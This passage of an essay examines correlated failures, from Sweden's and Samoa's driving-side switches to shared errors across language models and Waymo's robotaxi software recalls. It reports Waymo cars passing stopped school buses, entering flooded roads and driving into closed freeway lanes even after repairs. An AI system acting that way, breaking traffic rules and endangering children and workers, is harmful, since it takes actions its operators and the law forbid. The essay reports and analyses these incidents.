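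Lower speeds could have had the same effect whichever side people drove on. Months before the change, the Swedish government (1967) had told parliament that earlier speed limits had worked very well in reducing accidents, especially severe ones. Because the campaign, the extra police, the new limits and the change of side all came in the same few weeks, the figures cannot show how much each contributed.

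How long the fall in accidents lasted helps to narrow down its possible causes. Caution and intensive policing wear off, but drivers keep a better view when overtaking for as long as they drive on the right. Any benefit from the steering position should therefore have lasted beyond the first months. The return to earlier accident rates suggests that this benefit was small, or that something else, such as heavier traffic, hid it.

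Changes in the amount of traffic can hide almost any effect of a rule. Swedish road accidents rose from 6,507 in 1945 to 14,410 in 1946, according to Hansard (1967), the record of the British Parliament, presumably because people could drive freely again after the war. The driving side had not changed. Declines in deaths after the 1967 change also do not prove that it worked. Brüde and Elvik point out in *The turning point in the number of traffic fatalities* that road deaths peaked around 1970 in many highly motorised countries, and most of those countries had not changed sides.

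The early figures do show that 2 million vehicles could change sides overnight without a wave of collisions. They also support McAdams up to a point, because drivers followed the rule from the first morning even though most voters had rejected it twelve years earlier. Someone can prefer that the country drive on the left and still keep right once everyone else does. But the police were out in force, so the change does not show whether the announcement would have been enough without them.

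### Samoa in 2009

Samoa made the opposite change, from right to left, on 7 September 2009. It wanted cheaper second-hand cars and the same rule as most of its neighbours, according to McTiernan and Hillier in *Assessing the likely road safety implications of the Samoan road switch*. The government hoped that the many Samoans living in Australia and New Zealand would send used cars home.

Samoa's change of driving side left most vehicles already in the country with the mismatch between steering wheel and road side that Sweden had removed. The Supreme Court of Samoa (2009) recorded that 14,541 of the 18,789 vehicles, or 77 per cent, had the steering wheel on the left. A group called People Against Switching Sides challenged the change in court. Its supporters argued that drivers' ingrained habits would cause deaths and so breach the constitutional right to life, according to the Asian Development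 Bank's *Jackson vs. Attorney General, 2009 WSSC 122 (Samoa)*. The court ruled for the government ten days before the change.

Samoa's preparations resembled Sweden's on a smaller scale. According to Northwest Asian Weekly's *Chaos predicted as Samoa changes driving side, reality much calmer* (2009), the prime minister said the government had widened roads, put up new signs, repainted markings and built speed humps. The government also commissioned ARRB, an Australian research organisation, to review the plans for safety risks. ARRB's own article, *10 years since the Samoan road switch* (2019), calls the change a success.

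The Independent reported that the change went ahead without any crashes. This is weak evidence, because the country had fewer than 19,000 vehicles and a day without a reported crash may not be unusual there. Officials warned that the risk could rise in the following days if people became complacent before the new rule was a habit. The same loss of caution probably explains the Swedish figures.

### One date, one authority and one message

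In both countries, a single authority could set one date for everyone to switch sides. Samoa's legislature set the date in the *Road Transport Reform Act 2008*, almost seventeen months ahead. Sweden's government could also close the roads, move the signs and pay bus companies to rebuild their vehicles.

The authority also had to reach every driver. This was fairly easy because drivers lived in the country or entered it at known places, and the new rule could be stated in two words. A company can change the driving software of its whole fleet with one update, but governments had to rely on millions of people hearing the message, remembering it and trusting that others had heard it too.

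Sweden's road research institute reported in *Effekter av vidtagna trafiksäkerhetsåtgärder under perioden 1968-1976* (1978) that some groups of road users knew the traffic rules less well than they had just after the change. They still kept to the right, because every oncoming car reminded them to, but the effect of the 1967 campaign had faded for rules without such a reminder.

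## Independent drivers, shared software and the arithmetic of failure

On the morning that Sweden switched to driving on the right, any driver could have forgotten the new rule, but one driver's lapse would not have made the others forget it. Most mistakes on the road are independent in this way, but copies of one program share its flaws.

### Why road deaths make a steady count

In 2024, 39,254 people died on American roads, an average of 107 a day. If those deaths were independent, the daily count would have a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of about 10, because the standard deviation for many rare, independent events is close to the square root of the average. On the same assumption, the standard deviation for the whole year would be about 198 deaths, or half a per cent of the total.

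The actual yearly count of deaths can be nearly as steady. In Federal Highway Administration figures, deaths were 37,806 in 2016, 37,473 in 2017, 36,835 in 2018 and 36,355 in 2019, and the largest year-to-year change was 1.7 per cent. This steadiness makes a real change easy to see. In 2021 deaths rose by 4,223, about fifteen times the difference that chance alone would typically produce between two such years.

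The steady rate also made the deaths easier for society to bear. A hospital can plan for a few injured drivers on most nights, and an insurer can set next year's premiums from this year's claims. Neither could cope if a year's crashes all happened on one afternoon.

Some things make drivers fail together. Thick fog can turn one motorway collision into a pile-up of dozens of cars. On public holidays more people travel and more of them drink, so crashes can increase across a country. A car model with defective brakes gives thousands of drivers the same fault. But fog covers one region and lifts, and holidays come on known dates, so officials can compare each one with the same holiday a year earlier. Defective brakes are the closest to a software flaw, but they wear out at different times in different cars, so investigators may see the pattern while most of the cars can still stop.

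### The spread of failures

Suppose that N units, which could be cars or AI agents, each have a chance p of failing in a given period. Let r be the correlation between any two of them. It is 0 if one unit's failure gives no information about another's, and 1 if they always fail together. The average number of failures is Np whatever r is, but the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, depends heavily on it:

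Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The formula follows from scoring each unit 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. Each score has a variance of p(1 − p), so the N variances add up to Np(1 − p). Each score also has a covariance of r × p(1 − p) with each of the N − 1 others, so the covariances add up to N(N − 1) × r × p(1 − p). Adding the two totals gives the formula.

With 3,000 units and a chance of one in a thousand, the average is always 3 failures.

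| Correlation r | Average failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 9.6 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 30 |
| 1 | 3 | 95 |

At r = 0 the operator sees a few failures in most periods, and ten or more in only about one period in a thousand. At r = 1 all 3,000 units fail together in one period in a thousand, and none fail in the others. An operator who watched such a fleet for a hundred periods would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures, and might conclude that the fleet was safe.

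Very small correlations matter because the formula multiplies r by nearly the fleet size. A correlation of 0.001 doubles the standard deviation, although nobody could detect it by comparing two units.

Copies of one program don't have to fail together. If each of the 3,000 copies independently has one chance in a thousand of meeting a situation that the program handles badly, the correlation r is 0 even though the software is identical. Failures become correlated when many copies meet the same situation at once, or when an update changes the risk for all of them. Suppose that nine updates in ten are sound and the tenth gives every copy a 1 per cent chance of failing. The average is still 3 failures, but there are none after a sound update and about 30 after a bad one, although r is only about 0.009.

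### How many crashes it takes to see a change

Even when crashes are independent, officials need a great many of them to judge a rule. Suppose they want to know whether a new rule has cut deaths by 10 per cent, and compare two periods with the same length and the same amount of traffic. They accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing a change where none exists, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. If they expect D deaths in the first period and 0.9D in the second, the difference is 0.1D and its standard deviation is the square root of 1.9D. To meet both requirements, the difference must be about 2.8 standard deviations, so

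D = 2.8² × 1.9 / 0.1² ≈ 1,490

Each period must therefore be long enough for about 1,490 deaths at the old rate. The United States now reaches that number in two weeks. Massachusetts, which recorded 578 deaths in 1923, would have needed more than two and a half years before a new rule and as long after it. Its cars and roads would have changed in that time. Detecting a rule that halved deaths would have required periods long enough for only about 47 deaths each at the old rate.

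These figures also assume independence. If deaths clump together so that the variance doubles, officials need about twice as many deaths in each period.

A maker of self-driving cars faces a similar calculation when it wants to show that its system is no worse than the average driver. At the 2024 rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, the chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−1.19n/100,000,000), which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 252 million. If its fleet has driven that far without a death, the maker can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the system's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. If there had been one death, the fleet would need to drive about 399 million miles to support the same claim.

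Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were as safe as human drivers, based on the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are safer than people would take far longer. If their true death rate were 20 per cent lower, they would need about 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of proving it, or 518 years with the same fleet. Even that is optimistic, because the calculation treats the human rate as exactly known.

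Less serious crashes give evidence sooner because they are more common. The same method requires 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. The human figures for comparison are much less reliable, though. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25 per cent of injuries and 60 per cent of crashes go unreported.

Those miles are evidence about the version of the software that drove them, and a developer that updates its software every month will have replaced it many times before the fleet reaches 252 million miles. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list from a researcher who had revisited the problem with colleagues, takes a more generous view of what developers know. It argues that nobody would put a car on the road without good reasons to think it safe, and that safe miles add to that earlier confidence. The group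 had also studied how to allow for a change in the car or its use. But strong claims remained hard to prove, and depended heavily on how much confidence the developer could justify before the driving began.

The mileage figures also leave out failures that affect many cars at once. If a power cut would stop every car in a city, 252 million miles driven while the power was on would not reveal it.

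### How alike the errors of AI models are

Researchers have begun to measure how often different AI systems fail on the same problems. Most of this work gives questions with known answers to language models, the text-producing programs on which many AI agents run.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. When both models were wrong, they agreed 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second, against 13 and 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models that came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared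 more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for company and design.

In one simulation, employers used language models to rank real CVs and invited the top quarter for interview. If 20 employers had unrelated preferences, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would be rejected by all of them. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, all 20 rejected about 20 per cent of applicants. Some of those applicants may have been weak candidates whom any careful recruiter would turn down, so this agreement may not all be error.

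Random guessing is also too low a baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting and two models with nothing in common might both choose them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this by estimating how tempting each question's wrong answers were to the other models in the study. It compared 38 models on ten sets of test questions and measured agreement on wrong answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Agreement averaged 0.167 among the pairs whose writing had the most similar underlying patterns and 0.086 among the least similar. Differences between models therefore seem to reduce shared errors, but even the least similar pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

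The variance formula can also express the overlap as an equivalent number of independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. Dividing nine by the bracket in the formula, 1 + 8 × 0.39, gives about 2.2, so the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

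More judges would hardly have helped, because at that correlation even an unlimited number is equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of limit. Kohli estimated that human panels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. In this test, however, the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable readings.

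Two groups of agents with the same average correlation can have very different worst cases. One operator might run 3,000 agents on ten unrelated programs, with 300 copies of each. If all copies of a program fail together in one period out of 1,000, the average correlation between agents is about 0.1, and the operator loses 300 agents about once in 100 periods. A second operator's 3,000 agents might all depend on one online service, which fails once in 10,000 periods, and otherwise fail separately. If each agent still fails once in 1,000 periods overall, the average number of failures and the standard deviation are about the same as for the first operator, but the second operator sometimes loses all 3,000 agents at once.

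Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that the chance of all models failing at once can differ even if the correlation is identical for every pair. In tests of 67 models from 21 providers, every model got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2 per cent, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. Because 17 problems is a small number, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

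Multiple-choice tests may understate how often every model would fail at once in agent work, where there is usually no list of answers to choose from. When Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. Without the answer options, every model failed on 10 of the 79. Presumably some models had guessed correctly from the options.

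Multiple-choice tests can also exaggerate similarity. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions about future events. Much of that similarity may come from the events themselves, because when something happens that every sensible forecaster thought unlikely, they are all wrong in the same direction, even if they worked independently.

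Newer models still share errors. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from finance exams and financial reports, and repeated each question in altered forms. The models gave 60 per cent of their wrong answers consistently. Both were consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 items, whereas independent errors would have produced about 45 such items. One question could appear among these items in several forms, so a single shared misconception may have counted more than once.

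Copies of the same model are more alike than different models, but they do not always act identically. Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between six different models of similar quality. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents built on each of four models acted differently when given the same task again.

If 3,000 agents met the same problem at the same moment, and these correlations held for failures as rare as one in a thousand, the standard deviation of the number of failures would be about 85 with copies of one model and 61 with a mixture. Nobody has shown that the correlations hold for such rare failures, but the comparison suggests that buying agents from several makers would reduce the spread by only about a quarter.

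### Repairing every copy at once

Shared software also has the advantage that a developer can correct every copy after seeing one fail. Waymo, which operates robotaxis, has fixed faults this way through software recalls.

Suppose 3,000 cars share a flaw that makes each one fail, on average, once in 3,000 days. The first failure comes after about a day. If engineers need ten days to find the cause and send out a repair, about ten more cars fail in the meantime and none afterward. Now suppose 3,000 human drivers share a bad habit, and each gives it up only after a crash. They will have 3,000 crashes, spread over many years. The real difference would be smaller because people also learn from other people's accidents, but drivers cannot copy a lesson exactly from one another.

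Kalra and Groves (2017) later modelled this kind of learning in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. Their model includes how safe the cars are at first, how their safety changes and whether owners can upgrade them. They asked how far society should accept smaller risks in the short term for larger gains later.

The advantage of shared repair outweighs the risk of common failure under three conditions. First, the flaw must appear early in a few copies, before it can affect many. In the example, the failures stopped at eleven only because the cars encountered the flaw on different days. If the flaw were a mistake in handling 29 February, all 3,000 cars would fail on the same morning, and the repair would come too late.

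Correcting agents after they fail also works only if each failure does limited harm. A booking agent might make eleven duplicate appointments before its developer corrects it, and the clinics would lose a little time. But correcting a payment agent that has emptied eleven companies' accounts does not return the money.

Finally, the repair has to work, because it reaches every copy as quickly as the flaw did. In the example, the old flaw causes about one failure a day. Suppose that one repair in twenty contains a new fault that makes all 3,000 cars fail at once. A repair then causes 150 failures on average, as many as the old flaw causes in 150 days. If the developer first installs the repair on 30 cars, and any new fault shows up there, the average falls to 1.5. A trial like this would not catch a fault that appears only under rare conditions, such as the leap-day mistake.

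Also, a developer can repair only its own program. The tests of language models suggest that agents from different companies will share many weaknesses, and Kim and colleagues found the most overlap among the most accurate models. When one company's agent fails, its competitors' agents may well have the same weakness, and will keep it until their developers learn of the failure and fix the weakness.

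## Robotaxis as a test of fleet-wide correction

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities. All its cars use versions of one automated driving system. Waymo owns every car, so it can repair the whole fleet without waiting for individual owners to bring their cars to a garage.

When a company finds a safety defect in its vehicles, American law requires it to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and provide a remedy. If the remedy is a software update, the notice is called a software recall, even though the cars aren't returned. Waymo's filings give dates for most of the steps from the first incident to the repair of the last car. The counts below come from those filings, except the figure for the two November 2026 recalls, which comes from *Waymo Issues Two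 Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Filed | Cars | Fault | First known incident to full repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Hitting a pickup under tow | 32 days |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hitting a utility pole | 16 days |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting gates and chains | About 25 months |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses | 56 days |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Entering flooded roads | Limits on driving the same day, no full repair when filed |
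| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | 79 days |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moving off after a police officer's signal to stop | 182 days |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | No repair when filed |

### Towed trucks, poles and gates

On 11 December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that part of it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind, its software mispredicted where the pickup would go, and the car hit the pickup at low speed. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Neither collision hurt anyone.

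A person who had seen the first collision would probably have kept their distance. The second car ran the same program as the first, and Waymo had no time to change it in the few minutes between the collisions. The company began updating its cars nine days later and finished on 12 January.

The next fault appeared on 21 May 2024, when an empty Waymo pulled over in a Phoenix alley and struck a wooden utility pole. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to be present for the crash to happen. The pole stood inside the road's boundaries with no hard edge around it on the map, the software had given it a low damage score, it lay in the car's path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear. Testers could easily miss that combination, but a single crash revealed it. Waymo corrected the software and the map within 16 days.

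Waymo took far longer to correct its cars' collisions with gates and chains. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven such collisions, the earliest in December 2022. Waymo later told the agency about nine more. Its engineers already knew of the weakness and were working on it, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records that the release that greatly reduced the risk did not reach the last car until 26 December 2024. Some of these collisions involved a problem with how the software detected the barrier, and others a problem with how it responded. That suggests a general weakness, which is harder to repair than a single mistake.

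In all three cases Waymo had repaired every car before it filed the recall, so the filings gave the public a record of the correction but did not start it. In the case of the gates, Waymo filed more than four months after the last car got its update.

### The school-bus repair

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm, a hinged sign on its side, extended. Stopping delays the driver but protects the children, so this is a rule of restraint. Waymo had also programmed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, which is closer to a convention about who yields.

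According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the two rules did not conflict until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the way while the stop arm was still out. The fault therefore reached the whole fleet through a software update, the same channel Waymo uses for repairs.

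Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. A media report described a Waymo in Atlanta driving round a stopped school bus that same day, close to students getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October based on that one report. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

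By then Waymo's engineers had noticed that their cars were passing buses more often, and they found the cause in October. The company sent out an update between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule. Up to that point the correction looks exemplary, because a monitoring system caught the fault and every car had the repair 56 days after the first known case, with no collision in between.

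The school district in Austin, Texas, was less satisfied. It had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving at the hours when children were getting on and off buses. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo on 24 November to ask whether it had done so, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it eight days later. The district reported that violations had continued after the updates, with five in November and one on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

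On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with the repair still passed a school bus in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates accidents, published a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car, which was empty, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a member of Waymo's remote staff in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The person answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

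A Waymo and five vehicles driven by people passed that bus while it was loading. A century of traffic law had not corrected those five drivers. The November update could not have corrected the employee in Michigan, so Waymo would have to retrain its remote staff or stop its cars from accepting such an answer when the stop arm is in view.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school-bus incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

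Both statements can be true, because the periods before and after the repair differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and the query came about fifty weeks after. Suppose there were ten incidents before the repair and twelve after. If the twelve were spread over all fifty weeks, the weekly rate fell by 78 per cent. If they all happened before March, in the first fifteen weeks, the rate over those weeks was only 28 per cent lower than before the repair. In either case, if the update had removed the only cause, there would have been no incidents after it.

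Outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real figures. NHTSA's notice marks the total number of incidents as confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that follows AI failures. The public counts also differ. Waymo's filing mentions 12 citations, the Austin district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six more, while the notice lists eight citations from Austin. Some of these sources count citations and others count observed violations, much as the offices of the 1920s counted different sets of road deaths.

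### Floods and closed freeways

A fleet owner can also keep its cars away from a danger. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. The software detected water that might be too deep, but the car only slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on the same day Waymo barred its cars from places and times with a high risk of such floods. It was still developing the permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May. The first limits had apparently not been enough, because that month Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas as cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

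Freeway construction zones have been harder still. In Phoenix, one Waymo on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given its cars better information about planned closures. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where work was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that prioritised avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone.

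Those 13 events came within 38 days, about one every three days on average. If they had been independent, the chance of seven on any given day would have been less than one in ten million. The cars ran the same program and met the same closed lanes, so their failures clustered, as the variance formula predicts.

Waymo took its cars off freeways again and updated the software between 16 and 29 June. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a reposted news story, dates the return to 29 July in Phoenix. The dates may differ because passenger rides resumed later than other driving.

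The repair held for about three months at most. Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), an article on the car enthusiasts' website AutoSpies that summarises the company's filing. On 5 November three cars entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on another freeway. Officers had to block it with their vehicles, Freedom Bunker reports.

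On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on freeways, using a power it had gained only in April to restrict individual fleets. The DMV cited an "imminent hazard" to public safety from repeated incursions into places where people were working, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo also stopped freeway driving in its other markets, and on 19 November it filed a recall over closed lanes but offered no remedy, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports.

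Waymo's engineers corrected the cars' behaviour around freeway closures in April and again in June, and each time the fleet later met a closure that the correction did not cover. The June update may still have helped, but nobody outside the company knows how many closures the cars handled properly that summer. The cones, signs and police cars that close a lane can be arranged in so many ways that an update that handles last month's arrangements may not handle the next.

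The second recall filed on 19 November followed a crash on 8 May 2026, where an officer was directing traffic by hand. A Waymo stopped at the officer's signal, but crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. A human driver would have remembered the signal. Waymo finished correcting the fault on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

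The fleet's great advantage was that Waymo could take all its cars off the freeways at once, which no government could do with human drivers who misread cones. But its engineers needed weeks or months to find a repair, and it took weeks or months more on the road to learn whether the repair had worked.

### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025 a fire cut the power in San Francisco and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars stalled at the signals and blocked streets, and the company shut down its service. CBS News confirms that robotaxis shut down during the outage. The details come from *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), a summary by the aggregator HeadTopics that should be read with more caution. It reports that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that one emergency vehicle was delayed for 40 minutes.

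Human drivers who meet a dark signal can take turns, roughly as Hoover's committee proposed for junctions without signals. Some get it wrong, but rarely all at once, whereas the Waymos' failures were correlated. IEEE Spectrum describes an earlier case in which 20 cars run by Cruise, a rival, lost contact with their remote operations centre and trapped another driver in a traffic jam.

Relying on remote staff can turn a local difficulty into a wider one. Suppose that 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each answer takes half a minute. Eight or nine people can keep up. If a power cut makes every car ask every two minutes, the company needs 250 people, or cars wait in the road until somebody is free. This example may not match what happened in San Francisco, but any fleet that relies on such help has this weakness.

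Stopping is usually the safe response for a single car that cannot make sense of its surroundings, but dozens of cars stopping on the same evening may block ambulances and fire engines. None of the eight recalls concerns dark traffic signals, and a process built to find defects in a vehicle may not be suited to harm that appears only when many vehicles take the same cautious action.

### Comparisons with human drivers

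The incidents so far have been mostly harmless, and Waymo argues that its cars prevent far more harm than they cause. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that Waymo has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. HeadTopics reports another company figure, 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries.

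The precision of such a ratio depends on the number of crashes behind it. Suppose human drivers would have had 24 pedestrian injury crashes over the same miles and the robotaxis had 2. That is twelve times fewer, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 3 to 99 times fewer. With ten times as much driving, and 20 robotaxi crashes against an expected 240, the interval narrows to between 8 and 20 times fewer. Both samples indicate that the robotaxis are safer, but only the larger one would justify quoting a figure near twelve.

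Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025. At the average American rate, human drivers would have caused one or two deaths over that distance. Supporting a claim about deaths would take 252 million miles, even if none of the fleet's crashes had been fatal. At two million miles a week, the fleet would reach that distance around the end of 2026, though it has grown and could get there sooner. The company's strongest figures are therefore for injuries, which are more common than deaths.

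The comparison also needs human drivers on similar roads. Waymo launched freeway rides only in 2025, so most of its record comes from city streets and doesn't show how safe its cars are on freeways. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, which makes robotaxis look worse than they are if their own reports are more complete. But Waymo makes the comparison itself and chooses the human benchmark, which could bias the result in its favor. Regulators will face the same difficulty under the UN regulations of June 2026, which set the competent human driver as the standard.

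Some outside evidence is consistent with Waymo's claims. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) describes the cars as relatively safe and reports the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. Accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025 because the company put more cars on the road. The falling rate shows that the cars are getting better, but not how they compare with human drivers.

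Injury rates also don't reflect a danger until it has hurt someone. Waymo says that none of the eleven closed-lane incidents of October and November caused a collision or an injury. Even if the incidents were independent, eleven without harm would be compatible with a chance of harm as high as 24 per cent in each, since 0.76^11 is about 0.05. Three of the cars entered the same construction zone, so the evidence of safety is weaker still. The DMV could reasonably act on the incursions without waiting for a worker to be hit.

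On 23 January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. HeadTopics reports that the girl, aged nine, had climbed out of a car in a line of traffic, that the Waymo was doing about 17 miles an hour where the limit was 25, and that her injuries were minor. Investigators want to know whether the car was cautious enough for a street where parents were dropping off children. A human driver in the same crash might never have faced that question.

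### Results as a guide to regulation

In *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, published by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, law scholar Kevin Frazier and the institute's Adam Thierer draw on this record to argue that in AI policy, "Real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance." Two bills before Congress in 2017 would have created a national framework for self-driving cars, and both failed after safety groups warned that the public would become crash test dummies. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer concede that the bills would not have prevented all of those deaths, but think that introducing self-driving cars earlier and more widely would have saved many lives.

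Their strongest point is that delay also has victims, whom nobody can identify. Regulators will face an inquiry if they approve a car that kills someone, but probably not if they keep a safer car off the road for five years. Comparing new cars with perfection instead of with the drivers they replace would repeat the mistake of keeping safer cars off the road every year.

The size of the loss is much harder to establish. Two million miles a week is 104 million a year, or about one in every 32,000 miles Americans drive. At the average fatality rate, replacing human drivers over that distance would prevent about one death a year, even if the robotaxis never killed anybody. Saving thousands of lives a year would take a fleet thousands of times larger. The loss therefore depends on how much faster companies could have built and corrected their fleets if the bills had passed, and in 2024 Waymo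 was still fixing the problem of its cars hitting gates.

Missy Cummings, an engineer who advised NHTSA on safety, had already made the opposing case in an IEEE Spectrum article arguing that coding errors replace drivers' errors. She objected to a statistic often cited by supporters of self-driving cars, that human drivers cause 94 per cent of crashes. The NHTSA report behind the statistic described the driver's error as the last event in a chain and warned against treating it as the cause. The statistics committee of 1926 had made much the same complaint about crash report forms. If poor lighting or badly designed junctions also contributed to some of these crashes, removing the driver will not prevent all of them.

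Cummings also argues that a driving system needs constant maintenance because the world around it changes. In March 2023 a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. The company said its software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the length of an ordinary bus and rejected sensor data that showed where it really was.

Waymo's recalls support much of this. Its programmers introduced the school-bus fault while trying to improve the software, and the utility-pole crash exposed an error that had stayed hidden until four conditions coincided. But a hidden error is not always hard to mitigate once it is found. Waymo repaired the pole fault in 16 days, for example. Even if coding errors replace drivers' errors, they could hurt fewer people. Cummings's argument counts against the claim that software removes human error, but only the injury comparisons can show which kind of error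 does more harm, and so far they favour the software.

Someone who counts injuries could see California's ban as an overreaction, since the incidents hurt nobody, while someone who counts incursions into construction zones could reply that the DMV was responding to real events that recurred after a repair. Cummings wants regulators with enough technical knowledge to set limits on how self-driving cars operate, rather than a ban or a pause. Restricting the cars to surface streets until the company shows that it has corrected the fault comes close to that.

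Frazier and Thierer say that the 2017 bills in Congress would have left road safety mostly to the states and covered only the cars' design, construction and performance. California acted because of how the cars performed on its freeways, so if the bills had passed, courts might have had to decide whether the state could act. The federal remedy for the same fault was a recall in June, but the cars still entered closed lanes in October.

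## How AI agents acquire conventions

Waymo can give all its cars the same rule, but it can't set the rules for another company's cars. Similarly, when AI agents from different developers meet, their habits may not match. An agent can acquire habits that others share by copying people, practising with copies of itself, talking to its partner, or following a written protocol.

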